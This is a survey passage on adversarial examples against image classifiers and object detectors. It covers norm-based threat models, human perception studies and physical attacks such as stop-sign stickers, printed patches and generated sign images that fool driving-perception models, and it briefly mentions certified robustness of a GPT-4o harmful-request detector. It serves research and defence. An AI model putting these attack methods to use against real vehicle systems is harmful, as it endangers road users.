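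Basing each vote on more pixels raises accuracy but lowers the largest change that the method can certify, as *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extended the proof to the weaker but often useful claim that the right label stays among the classifier's top few. It also showed that hardly any stronger guarantee is possible without knowing more about the underlying network.

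### Words, file features and stickers

Counting changes is natural when an input consists of separate items, such as words, that it makes little sense to change slightly. Lowd and Meek's spammer faced yes-or-no features, and every change counted equally, so the spammer was minimising an L0 distance, the number of words to add or remove. Features of a program file are also either present or absent. Papernot and colleagues expected attacks that change few features to make evasion much easier for malware, which is harder to alter freely than an image.

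Text also puts a natural upper limit on the budget, because changing enough words changes the message. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar random-voting method to a detector of harmful requests built on GPT-4o. On average, the proof covered changes to about two tokens, the words or word fragments that such models read. This is a small number, but according to the paper it is relatively close to the number of changes at which a person would no longer read the text as the same harmful request.

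A sticker on a road sign also changes part of the picture a lot and leaves the rest alone. Zhong and Liu cite such stickers, along with broken pixels in LED screens, as reasons to study sparse changes. But a sticker covers adjacent pixels, while the attacks above may change pixels anywhere in the picture. Zhong and Liu therefore also measure distance as the smallest number of pixel groups, such as 3 by 3 squares, needed to cover every changed pixel. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) handles single values, pixels and groups with one algorithm.

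The number of pixels a sticker covers also depends on how far away the camera is. If a sign fills 32 by 32 pixels of the camera image, a sticker on 5% of it changes about 51 pixels. Once the car is close enough for the sign to fill 128 by 128, the same sticker changes about 819. A 20-pixel budget would allow a sticker on about 2% of the distant sign, but on only about 0.1% of the near one.

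## Whether a small norm means a change people would not notice

For both the L-infinity and L0 threat models, researchers assume that an altered image within the budget still shows what the original showed, and that a person would not notice the change. Robust accuracy depends only on the first assumption, because the test counts any answer other than the original label as an error. The second is stricter, since a person can see that a photo has become grainy and still recognise the dog in it.

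Many papers assume both claims. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) still defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible changes and notes that researchers commonly limit them with L-infinity, Euclidean or L0 norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used such norms in attacks. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

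### Harmless changes with a large norm

A row of eight pixels that alternate between black and white has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. If the stripes move one pixel to the right and the pattern continues at the left edge, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. All eight pixels have changed by 1, so the L0 distance is 8 and the L-infinity distance is 1. These are the largest values possible, but a person sees the same fine stripes. If the stripes are four pixels wide, the same shift turns 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The L0 distance falls to 2, but the L-infinity distance is still 1, far above a budget of 8/255.

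Photos can also change by a large norm without looking different to a person. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small photos, of a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. In each photo, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values differed from the original, and the largest change was at least 0.87. A person still sees the same dog and horse, but a network labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck. According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), networks trained against L-infinity changes are still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

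Image-quality engineers knew about this mismatch before the term "adversarial examples" existed. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a photo of Albert Einstein in several ways and computed the average squared change for each version. Versions with the same average squared change are equally far from the original in Euclidean distance. Six versions, including a brightened, a blurred, a noisy and a heavily compressed one, had values between 306 and 313 but differed dramatically in visual quality. Shifting the whole photo slightly left or right gave a value of about 870, with a negligible loss of quality.

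Another of Wang and Bovik's examples applies to every norm in this family. They made one copy of a photo by adding 20 brightness steps to every pixel, and a second by adding or subtracting 20 at random. Both copies have an L-infinity distance of 20/255 from the original and an L0 distance equal to the number of pixels, but the first is merely brighter while the second is covered in noise. The norms don't depend on the sign of a change, the pixels around it or the picture underneath. Noise of uniform strength is obvious on a smooth area such as a face but hardly visible on a textured one.

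A change can also be obvious without changing what the image shows. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) added noise, motion blur or extra colour saturation to a photo of a rose hip. Each altered photo was at an L-infinity distance of 240/255 from the original and still showed a rose hip. Zimmerli laid geometric patterns over photos, using a setting that was among the most damaging to the classifiers. Six people choosing among ten classes still got more than 93% right at every difficulty level.

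### Small changes that alter the label

Suppose a digit classifier begins by turning every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so hardly any change smaller than 0.5 affects the result, and the classifier is very robust under L-infinity. But if someone adds strokes to a 1 in grey of brightness 0.45 to make it a 4, the first step erases the strokes and the classifier still outputs 1. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, used a classifier of this kind to illustrate invariance-based adversarial examples. These are changes within the budget that alter the true label while the classifier keeps its old answer:

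f(x + δ) = f(x) = y, although the true label of x + δ is no longer y.

To find such images without using any particular classifier, they started from an MNIST digit and searched the training set for the closest picture of a different digit. They allowed small rotations, shifts and resizing, which rarely alter what a digit is. For L0, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and kept only those needed to turn one digit into the other. For L-infinity, they moved every pixel towards the other digit as far as the budget allowed. The successful L0 examples changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average.

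Forty people then labelled these images, mixed with unaltered digits. The same group's follow-up paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), reports that people switched to a new label for 55% of the L0 images, 21% of the L-infinity images at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. The text of the 2019 paper gives lower counts, 48 and 14 out of 100, for images where at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand within the 0.4 budget, people switched labels on 88% of them.

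Tramèr and colleagues then ran classifiers on the images that people now labelled differently. The table shows how often, in per cent, four of these classifiers gave the new human label.

| Classifier | L0 images | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Trained against L-infinity changes of 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Trained against Euclidean changes of 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |
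| Defence designed for L0 changes | 38 | 19 | 27 |

All four models agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. Some of the images in the table lie outside the budget a defence was built for, so those entries are not attacks on that defence. Within their own budgets, the L-infinity defence scored 0% and the L0 defence 38%. The 0.3 column is also based on few images.

The gap between defended and undefended networks depends on which undefended network is used. The undefended network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 images and none of the L-infinity ones, about the same as the network trained against L-infinity changes. Better evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even those with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often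 than a network with no defence.

Mathematical guarantees do not remove the problem. One MNIST classifier was proven to keep the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change with a norm of at most 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, and for these images that label was often wrong.

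Tramèr and colleagues explain why such classifiers still do well on ordinary tests. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so crude features can predict a digit's label without defining it. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and is hard to change within the budget. Also training the classifiers on rotated and shifted digits made them agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

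### No budget fits every change

If a distance measure rates some label-changing edits as smaller than some harmless ones, no budget (the largest distance allowed) can separate the two. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photo with a pineapple, at a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise at the same distance was imperceptible. A classifier that resists every change up to 19 must call the pineapple a goldfinch. With a budget just under 19, a classifier could pass the test even if the noise changed its answer. Photos with small objects always have this problem, because covering a small object takes only a small change.

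They also proved that a distance without this flaw would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because it would let one label any picture correctly by finding the nearest picture with a known label. The result applies only to a perfect distance, so better but imperfect ones remain possible.

The problem also occurs at L-infinity budgets much smaller than those used on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Changes of 32/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture from one class towards another. Bartoldson and colleagues had people check photos attacked at the standard 8/255 and found that some no longer matched their labels.

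### Tests with people

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm guarantees that people give the same label. They recruited 399 people online and showed each of them one kind of image, either unaltered, altered to mislead a network, or altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. The networks were the adversarially trained ones from Mądry and colleagues. To mislead people, a member of the team altered digits by hand in a photo editor, and an algorithm altered photos by steering the attack towards images that looked less like the original. The table shows how often people chose the original label, in per cent.

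| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to mislead the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance of 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The L0 result weakens the assumption most, because the saliency-map attack needed a similar number of pixels. The other two budgets are well above current practice. A distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and 6 is twelve times the usual Euclidean limit on CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller budgets might prevent attacks from fooling people, but might also prevent them from fooling networks. They add that their results do not show that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were perceptible, since an attack may make imperceptible changes even when its budget allows perceptible ones. Their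 study measured whether people named the same object, which is an easier test to pass than whether they noticed any change.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether changes computed only to mislead networks also sway people. In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that cut the viewing short, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed each change against ten networks, with a layer added in front to imitate the blurring of the human eye. They let each pixel change by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, which people could notice but which would not change the label an unhurried viewer gave. As a control, they added the same change upside down.

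People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the controls, so lower image quality alone does not explain the effect. In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog". They chose the attacker's class more than half the time. Elsayed and colleagues report that people without a time limit were generally not fooled.

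Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found reasons for caution about that experiment. When 50 people did the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, they got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong and 8.9% of the controls, so part of the effect may come from changes that cover parts that help identify the animal. Their main experiments used smaller changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps and no time limit, with nearly 400 people in each. Participants saw two altered versions of one photo side by side. In one experiment, the researchers had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat.

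With a change of two brightness steps, people in that experiment made the choice the attacker wanted on 52% of trials, while a network that the researchers had not used to build the pictures did so on 85.3%. The average human bias grew with the size of the change, from about three to seven percentage points above chance. The effect is reliable across hundreds of people but tiny for any one of them, and the forced choice was designed to reveal it. When people had to label a single picture, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

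*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reached a more sceptical conclusion about whether people agree with networks on such images. The agreement was weak, varied widely between participants and images, and fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. A bias of 52%, where chance is 50%, is also near chance, so the two findings are compatible. The human studies support the claim that small computed changes usually don't alter the label people give an image, but not the claim that the changes have no effect on people.

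### Other ways to measure a change

Euclidean distance, or L2, is the simplest alternative to L-infinity and L0. It is quick to compute, has a smooth gradient when squared, and makes projection easy. But it doesn't cap the change to individual pixels, and it isn't much better at matching what people see, as the Einstein and goldfinch pictures show. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and identical pictures score 1. SSIM works well for the brightened Einstein, which scores 0.987, but the slightly shifted one scores about 0.40, lower than the blurred one at 0.64. A variant called CW-SSIM gives the shifted photo 0.933. SSIM can also be too high for pictures that look different. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors and got 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for adding noise to the original photo.

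Learned perceptual distances compare the signals that two pictures produce inside a neural network. Their developers fit them to people's judgements of which of two distorted pictures looks closer to a reference. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) built a threat model on one of them, LPIPS, and compared it in a human study with five narrower threat models, including L-infinity, Euclidean distance and recolouring. When the changes were equally visible, the two attacks limited by LPIPS were the strongest, even though each classifier had been trained against the attack it faced.

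This approach is less trustworthy than a fixed measure, because an attacker can fool the network that measures similarity. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used barely visible changes to reverse the metrics' rankings in cases where people had unanimously picked the closer of two pictures. The set of allowed images is also no longer convex, so an attack can project onto it only approximately and with considerable computation. For tasks where even experts find similarity hard to judge, there may be no good human judgements to train on.

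Muthukumar and colleagues drop perception and measure how far a change moves a picture towards another class. For an image x, their "projected displacement" compares the change δ with up to 50 stored training pictures z from each other class:

threat(x, δ) = max over z of [ max(0, δ · (z − x)) / (½ ‖z − x‖²) ],

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖z − x‖ is the Euclidean distance. A change that takes x halfway to a picture of another class gets a threat of at least 1. The opposite change gets 0 for that picture. The allowed set is convex, so existing attacks such as AutoAttack need little adaptation.

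They tested projected displacement on 150 corruptions of ImageNet photos, from noise and blur to fog. Any L-infinity limit strict enough to exclude label-changing differences also excluded many harmless corruptions. Projected displacement and the learned distance DreamSim both allowed most of the harmless ones, though both still rated severe fog and snow as high threats. But the label-changing cases were differences between whole photos of different classes, which are much cruder than swapping a goldfinch for a pineapple. Projected displacement also depends on which training pictures it stores, and a low score does not mean that people would not notice the change, since the measure allows heavy noise.

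A tester can also use a list of named distortions, such as rotations, blur and recolouring, each with its own limit. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* argues for testing several, because any single simple type is probably insufficient. Each distortion on the list is easy to understand, but the list doesn't cover the worst case among distortions it leaves out. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that training on particular corruptions can also make a network fit those and little else.

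Recent papers that still use the norms often make more modest claims about them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as mathematically explicit threat models, but not as perfect models of human perception. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for L-infinity budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The paper avoids calling any of these changes imperceptible. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a lower score on LPIPS or DISTS, a similar measure, as evidence of less measured distortion, not as proof that people cannot see the change.

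## From digital images to stickers on road signs

In the experiments so far, the attacker edited the pixel values in an image file, and the model received exactly those values. An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign changes the sign itself, and a camera then produces the pixel values that the model receives.

An attacker who alters a real sign has less control over the camera image than one who edits the image file directly. As a car drives from 40 feet (12 metres) to 5 feet (1.5 metres) from a sign, the sign becomes eight times as wide in the image and fills 64 times as many pixels, and the viewing angle changes too. Light, weather and dirt on the sign or lens alter the colours. The attacker cannot change the trees or sky behind the sign, as a digital attack can. Printers cannot produce every colour a file can store, and they get others slightly wrong. A very small change may also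 disappear in the camera's noise.

Fine patterns fade with distance. Suppose a digital attack raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 8 brightness steps in a checkerboard, and the attacker prints the result as a sign. At some distance, each camera pixel covers one printed pixel. From twice as far away, it covers roughly four, two raised and two lowered, so the changes average out to zero. A black sticker the size of a hand still appears as a black patch at that distance.

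A pixel budget therefore no longer describes what the attacker may do. One sticker changes a different number of pixels, by different amounts, in every frame of a video, so it has no single L0 or L-infinity size. The attacker is also free to put a black sticker on a white letter, which changes the pixel values by nearly their whole range, about 30 times the usual 8/255. The main limits are which surfaces the attacker can reach, what they can print, and whether people who see the result will remove it. Almost every attack on road signs described below is plain to see, although *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still describes the perturbations as imperceptible to human eyes.

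### Printed images and a phone camera

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested whether digital attacks still work after the altered images are printed and photographed. They computed changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and printed the altered pictures and the originals on an office printer. They photographed the pages with a phone, and software used codes in the corners of each page to cut out the pictures and straighten them. They defined the destruction rate as the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier got right again after this process.

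The table compares three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, a version that takes many small steps, and a many-step attack that aims for the class the classifier ranks as least likely. Each row gives percentages for 102 randomly chosen images. Accuracy on photos of the unaltered images was between 66% and 80%.

| Attack and budget | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of the prints | Destruction rate |
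|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16/255 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| One step, 2/255 | 35.3 | 54.5 | 61.1 |
| Many steps, 16/255 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 40.4 |
| Many steps, 2/255 | 28.4 | 62.6 | 71.7 |
| Least likely class, 16/255 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 |
| Least likely class, 2/255 | 20.6 | 68.6 | 82.1 |

At 16/255, the most effective attack on digital images became the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps rely on subtle adjustments that printing and photography destroy. Limiting the test to images that the classifier got confidently wrong before printing raised the destruction rate of the least-likely-class attack to 87.5% and lowered that of the one-step attack to 5.1%. In separate tests on digital files, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up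 to 80% or 90% of the many-step ones.

Kurakin and colleagues made no effort to help their images survive being photographed, so a determined attacker could do more than their results show. But they took all their photos indoors, with the camera pointing almost straight at the page, and those conditions are much easier for an attacker than the ones at a roadside.

### The camera moves

A car's camera records a sign from many distances and angles, so an attack has to work from most of them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that existing attacks do not. They altered photos of stop signs by up to 51 brightness steps, printed them on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO, a widely used object detector, on the new photos.

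At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues had also made prints with the one-step method against a sign classifier, and these had more effect at the longer distance. YOLO found them 70% as often as the unaltered signs at 0.5 metres and 23% as often at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works best at a particular distance. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one run, YOLO labelled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and got it right in all the others, so a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would have stopped.

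The YOLO measurements are limited evidence because the detector missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to show an effect. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack tried to change all of YOLO's outputs, most of which were unrelated to the stop sign, and so may have been weaker than necessary. But their main point did not depend on YOLO. All the attacks they tested had been optimised for a single view, and they asked whether anyone could build an example that works from most views. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

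### Optimising over many views

The answer came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation, includes the changes of view in the search itself. The attacker chooses a range of transformations T, such as rotations, changes of size, lighting and camera noise, and looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

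the average, over transformations t drawn from T, of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Here t(x′) is the picture the classifier receives after transformation t, and d measures how far it is from the same view of the original object. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises a visible change. At each step, the search draws a new sample of views, computes the gradient for each and follows the average gradient.

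Suppose an attacker has two candidate patterns and two views of a sign, near and far. The first pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in the near view and 0.01 in the far one, and the second gives it 0.6 in both. An attacker who optimises over the near view alone would choose the first pattern. An attacker who maximises the average log probability over both views would choose the second, which averages −0.5 compared with −2.3 for the first, because the logarithm heavily penalises a near-zero probability in any view.

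For solid objects, the attacker changes the surface colouring and uses a 3D renderer to produce the views. Once the pose is fixed, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of the surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is simple to compute.

Athalye and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 flat images with random target labels. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label in 96.4% of randomly transformed views. For 200 altered 3D objects in simulation, the average was 83.4%. They then had an altered turtle and baseball 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photos of each from many sides. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photos, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photos and correctly in ten. It labelled unaltered copies of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong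 labels were similar to the target. After "rifle", the most common label for the turtle was "revolver".

This answered the objection about angles better than the one about distance. The simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3 units, while a sign's distance from an approaching car shrinks by a much larger factor. Robustness to more views also required larger changes. The average change per pixel, measured in a colour space meant to match human vision, was about 100 times as large for the 3D objects as for the flat images. Athalye and colleagues add that some ranges of views are too wide for any pattern to cover.

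Their distance term d also differs from the usual budget. It measures the distance between the two objects as the classifier receives them, averaged over views, and the attack balances that distance against success instead of keeping it under a fixed maximum.

### The stop-sign stickers

The altered stop sign that readers most often meet in accounts of adversarial examples is the work of Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted a single set of stickers that would make a classifier read a real stop sign as another sign of their choice from many positions. Their method searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

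λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + the average over views xᵢ of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ).

- M is a mask, a grid of ones where the attacker may put stickers and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying δ by it removes every change to the background, and the attacker can give the permitted area the shape of ordinary graffiti.
- λ‖M·δ‖ is the size penalty. A larger λ gives fainter stickers, but unlike a budget ε it rules nothing out.
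- NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Eykholt and colleagues took it from the earlier attack on face recognition that used printed eyeglass frames. For each colour in the stickers, it multiplies the distances from that colour to all the printable ones, then adds up the results. With printable greys of 0, 0.5 and 1, a grey of 0.5 scores 0, while a grey of 0.25 scores 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.05.
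- The views xᵢ are partly real photos of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, and partly synthetic variations in brightness, cropping and position. Tᵢ turns and moves the stickers to match the sign in each view.
- J is the loss on the target label y*, and f is the classifier.

Eykholt and colleagues argued that purely synthetic transformations can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected to relying on photos because taking and preparing many of them for every object can be expensive or impossible, and because it is unclear how to extend the approach to three-dimensional shapes.

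Eykholt and colleagues made white-box attacks on two classifiers that they had trained themselves. One recognised the 17 most common signs in a US dataset and was 91% accurate on test images. The other recognised German signs, with US stop signs swapped in, and was 95.7% accurate. The researchers took still images from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed the sign while driving towards it from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often, in per cent, the classifiers gave the attackers' chosen label.

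| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier and target | Still images | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with a faint pattern, covering the whole sign | US, "speed limit 45" | 100 | 100 |
| Black and white stickers | US, "speed limit 45" | 100 | 84.8 |
| Stickers in the shape of graffiti | US, "speed limit 45" | 66.7 | – |
| Black and white stickers | German, "speed limit 80" | 80 | 87.5 |

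The US classifier read the unaltered sign correctly in every position and every frame, so the stickers caused the errors. However, the 100% for stickers is based on 15 images, and the classifier's confidence in "speed limit 45" ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. It was lowest from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, where the classifier gave "stop" 0.31.

The models limit these results more than the sample size does, because they were small academic classifiers rather than software from a car. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped each image to the sign by hand, so the classifier always received a neatly framed sign. When they cropped the images at random instead, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers gave a wrong label, whether or not it was the chosen one, 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

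### Detectors have to find the sign first

A moving car's software needs a detector to find signs, because no one crops the pictures by hand. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the altered signs of Eykholt and colleagues, and both still found them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). They argued that a detector imprecisely chooses its own box around a sign, so a pattern that depends on one particular framing reaches the classifying part of the detector shifted and rescaled.

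Two months later, three of the four objectors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, showed in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that a detector could be fooled after all. A tiny change to a single photo could hide a stop sign from Faster R-CNN, but halving the photo's resolution and then restoring it undid this in all ten cases. To hide the sign in many frames, they had to optimise a pattern over several videos, which produced a large, obvious change that the same treatment hardly affected.

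Lu and colleagues printed three adversarial patterns and stuck them over a real sign. Faster R-CNN detected the two milder ones about as often as an ordinary sign nearby. It detected the most extreme one in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the ordinary sign. Small stickers covering only part of the sign mostly failed to fool the detector. Lu and colleagues took these results as evidence that the detector's step of choosing a bounding box acts as a natural defence.

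Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then used stickers to fool YOLO v2, which divides the scene into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each. Their new loss is the highest probability of "stop sign" in any box, and the attack lowers it until it falls below the detection threshold. They also moved and rotated the sign at random during the search, because their first patterns stopped working when the sign appeared elsewhere in the picture. They replaced the size penalty with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches over fine checkerboards. This increased the distance at which the attack worked.

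They filmed the altered signs while moving towards them, starting 30 feet away. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which the detector missed the sign. The search did not use Faster R-CNN, so the results for that detector measure how well the attack transfers.

| Detector | Alteration | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| YOLO v2 | Two stickers | 85.0 | 63.5 |
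| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9 | 40.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two stickers | 58.9 | 18.9 |

Whether hiding the sign in 63.5% of frames is enough depends on how a car combines frames. Under the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had in mind, it would be. But a car that keeps detected signs in memory, as commercial systems commonly do, has to detect this one only once. If frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign ten times in a row would be 0.635^10, or about 1%. Real frames are not independent, so the true chance could be much higher. For instance, Eykholt and colleagues report that the stickers failed especially often when part of the sign had left the picture. They also say that poor light, long distances and sharp angles hide the details that the attack needs, and they tested only the detector, not a complete driving system.

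The same paper reports an appearing attack. In 25% to 79% of frames from within 10 feet, YOLO v2 detected stop signs where there were only stickers on a wall and a cupboard. The result was preliminary and depended heavily on the stickers' size and surroundings.

Around the same time, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN to make it report specific wrong labels. They adapted expectation over transformation to raise the target label's score in all the boxes the detector proposes. Euclidean distance was a poor measure of what people would accept. When they weakened the penalty enough for the pattern to survive outdoors, the result was hard to recognise as a stop sign. They solved this by manually restricting changes to the red area, leaving the white letters alone.

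Even so, the signs needed conspicuous patterns. Indoors, the detector labelled the strongest "person" pattern as a person from 13 of 15 positions, but the fainter version from only two. The pattern also failed at 60 degrees, an angle that Chen and colleagues had not simulated. In a parking lot, they drove towards each strong pattern at 5 to 15 miles an hour, with a real stop sign next to it as a control. The detector found the real sign in every frame. In 405 frames of the "person" sign, it detected a stop sign in one, a person in 190 and nothing in 214. It did not detect the other two altered signs as stop signs in any of their 445 and 367 frames.

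These are the strongest results against a detector from this period, but they depended on knowing the model. Six of seven other detectors still found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photos of the untargeted pattern. The "person" pattern transferred better, but only to some of them. Chen and colleagues also pointed out that a car is unlikely to use a general-purpose detector that recognises objects such as sports balls.

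### Patches that work on any scene

All the attacks above start from a particular object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped this requirement, along with any attempt to keep the change small. They looked for a single printed patch that makes a classifier report a chosen class wherever someone puts it. The patch p maximises

the average, over images x, transformations t and locations l, of log P(target label | A(p, x, l, t)),

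where A pastes the transformed patch into the image at the given location. Because the average also runs over images, the patch cannot rely on any particular background.

"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) describes a test of a printed patch on VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. VGG16 labeled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch next to the banana, it labeled the photo "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown et al. think the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a photo that may contain several things. The classifier therefore learns to pick the most salient one, and a computed patch can be more salient than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster, the same size as the patch, was much less effective.

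Brown and colleagues built the patch using five networks together. When they built one using four networks and tested it on the fifth, it still worked. A patch that must work in any scene has to be much larger than a change to a single known photo. A printed patch also had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. A version disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effect.

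Brown and colleagues deliberately chose a visible change, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and someone who notices a strange sticker may take it for art. They concluded that defending against small perturbations is not enough, since such a defence may offer no protection against a large change in one place.

### Generated images and plain stickers

Recent sign attacks have moved further from small pixel changes. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) places plain black or white stickers in the same position on every sign. It compares one sticker with two, in different combinations of black and white. The stickers have no fine pattern that could be lost in printing or at a distance, and an attacker does not need to compute a new design for each sign. But a fixed position cannot exploit each sign's particular weak points.

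Other attackers use an image generator to draw the pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* presents DiffSign, an appearing attack that uses a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from a written description, to create patterns meant to look like logos or street art. According to the paper, older pixel-by-pixel patterns draw attention because they look like noise, and they fit the model they were built on too closely to transfer well to other models.

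Image generators produce whole scenes, so the search may put the misleading pattern in the background, where the attacker cannot use it. When the search focused on only part of the intended object, the attack succeeded 19.2% of the time. DiffSign therefore crops the picture to the object during the search. It also uses a second model that scores how well pictures match text to steer the result away from readable features such as the word "STOP".

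The printed images succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and types of sign. The paper reports that this is about 3.6 times the rate of an earlier attack with generated images and 4.9 times that of a pixel-based one. The attack was developed with full knowledge of a model, but it also transferred across seven sign-recognition models. It caused unnecessary emergency stops every time in a test of the wider driving system, while the older attacks never did. Inspecting the real signs would not reveal the attack, because the image can go on a billboard or the back of a van.

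The method still depends on what the generator has learned to draw. Without extra guidance, it succeeded 82.2% of the time for a stop sign but only 14.6% for a Chinese speed-limit sign, which was not in the generator's training data. DiffSign is designed to close this gap with a reference picture or a written description of the style, so the attacker has to supply some of the information the generator lacks about an unfamiliar sign.

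## Whether altered signs fool real cars

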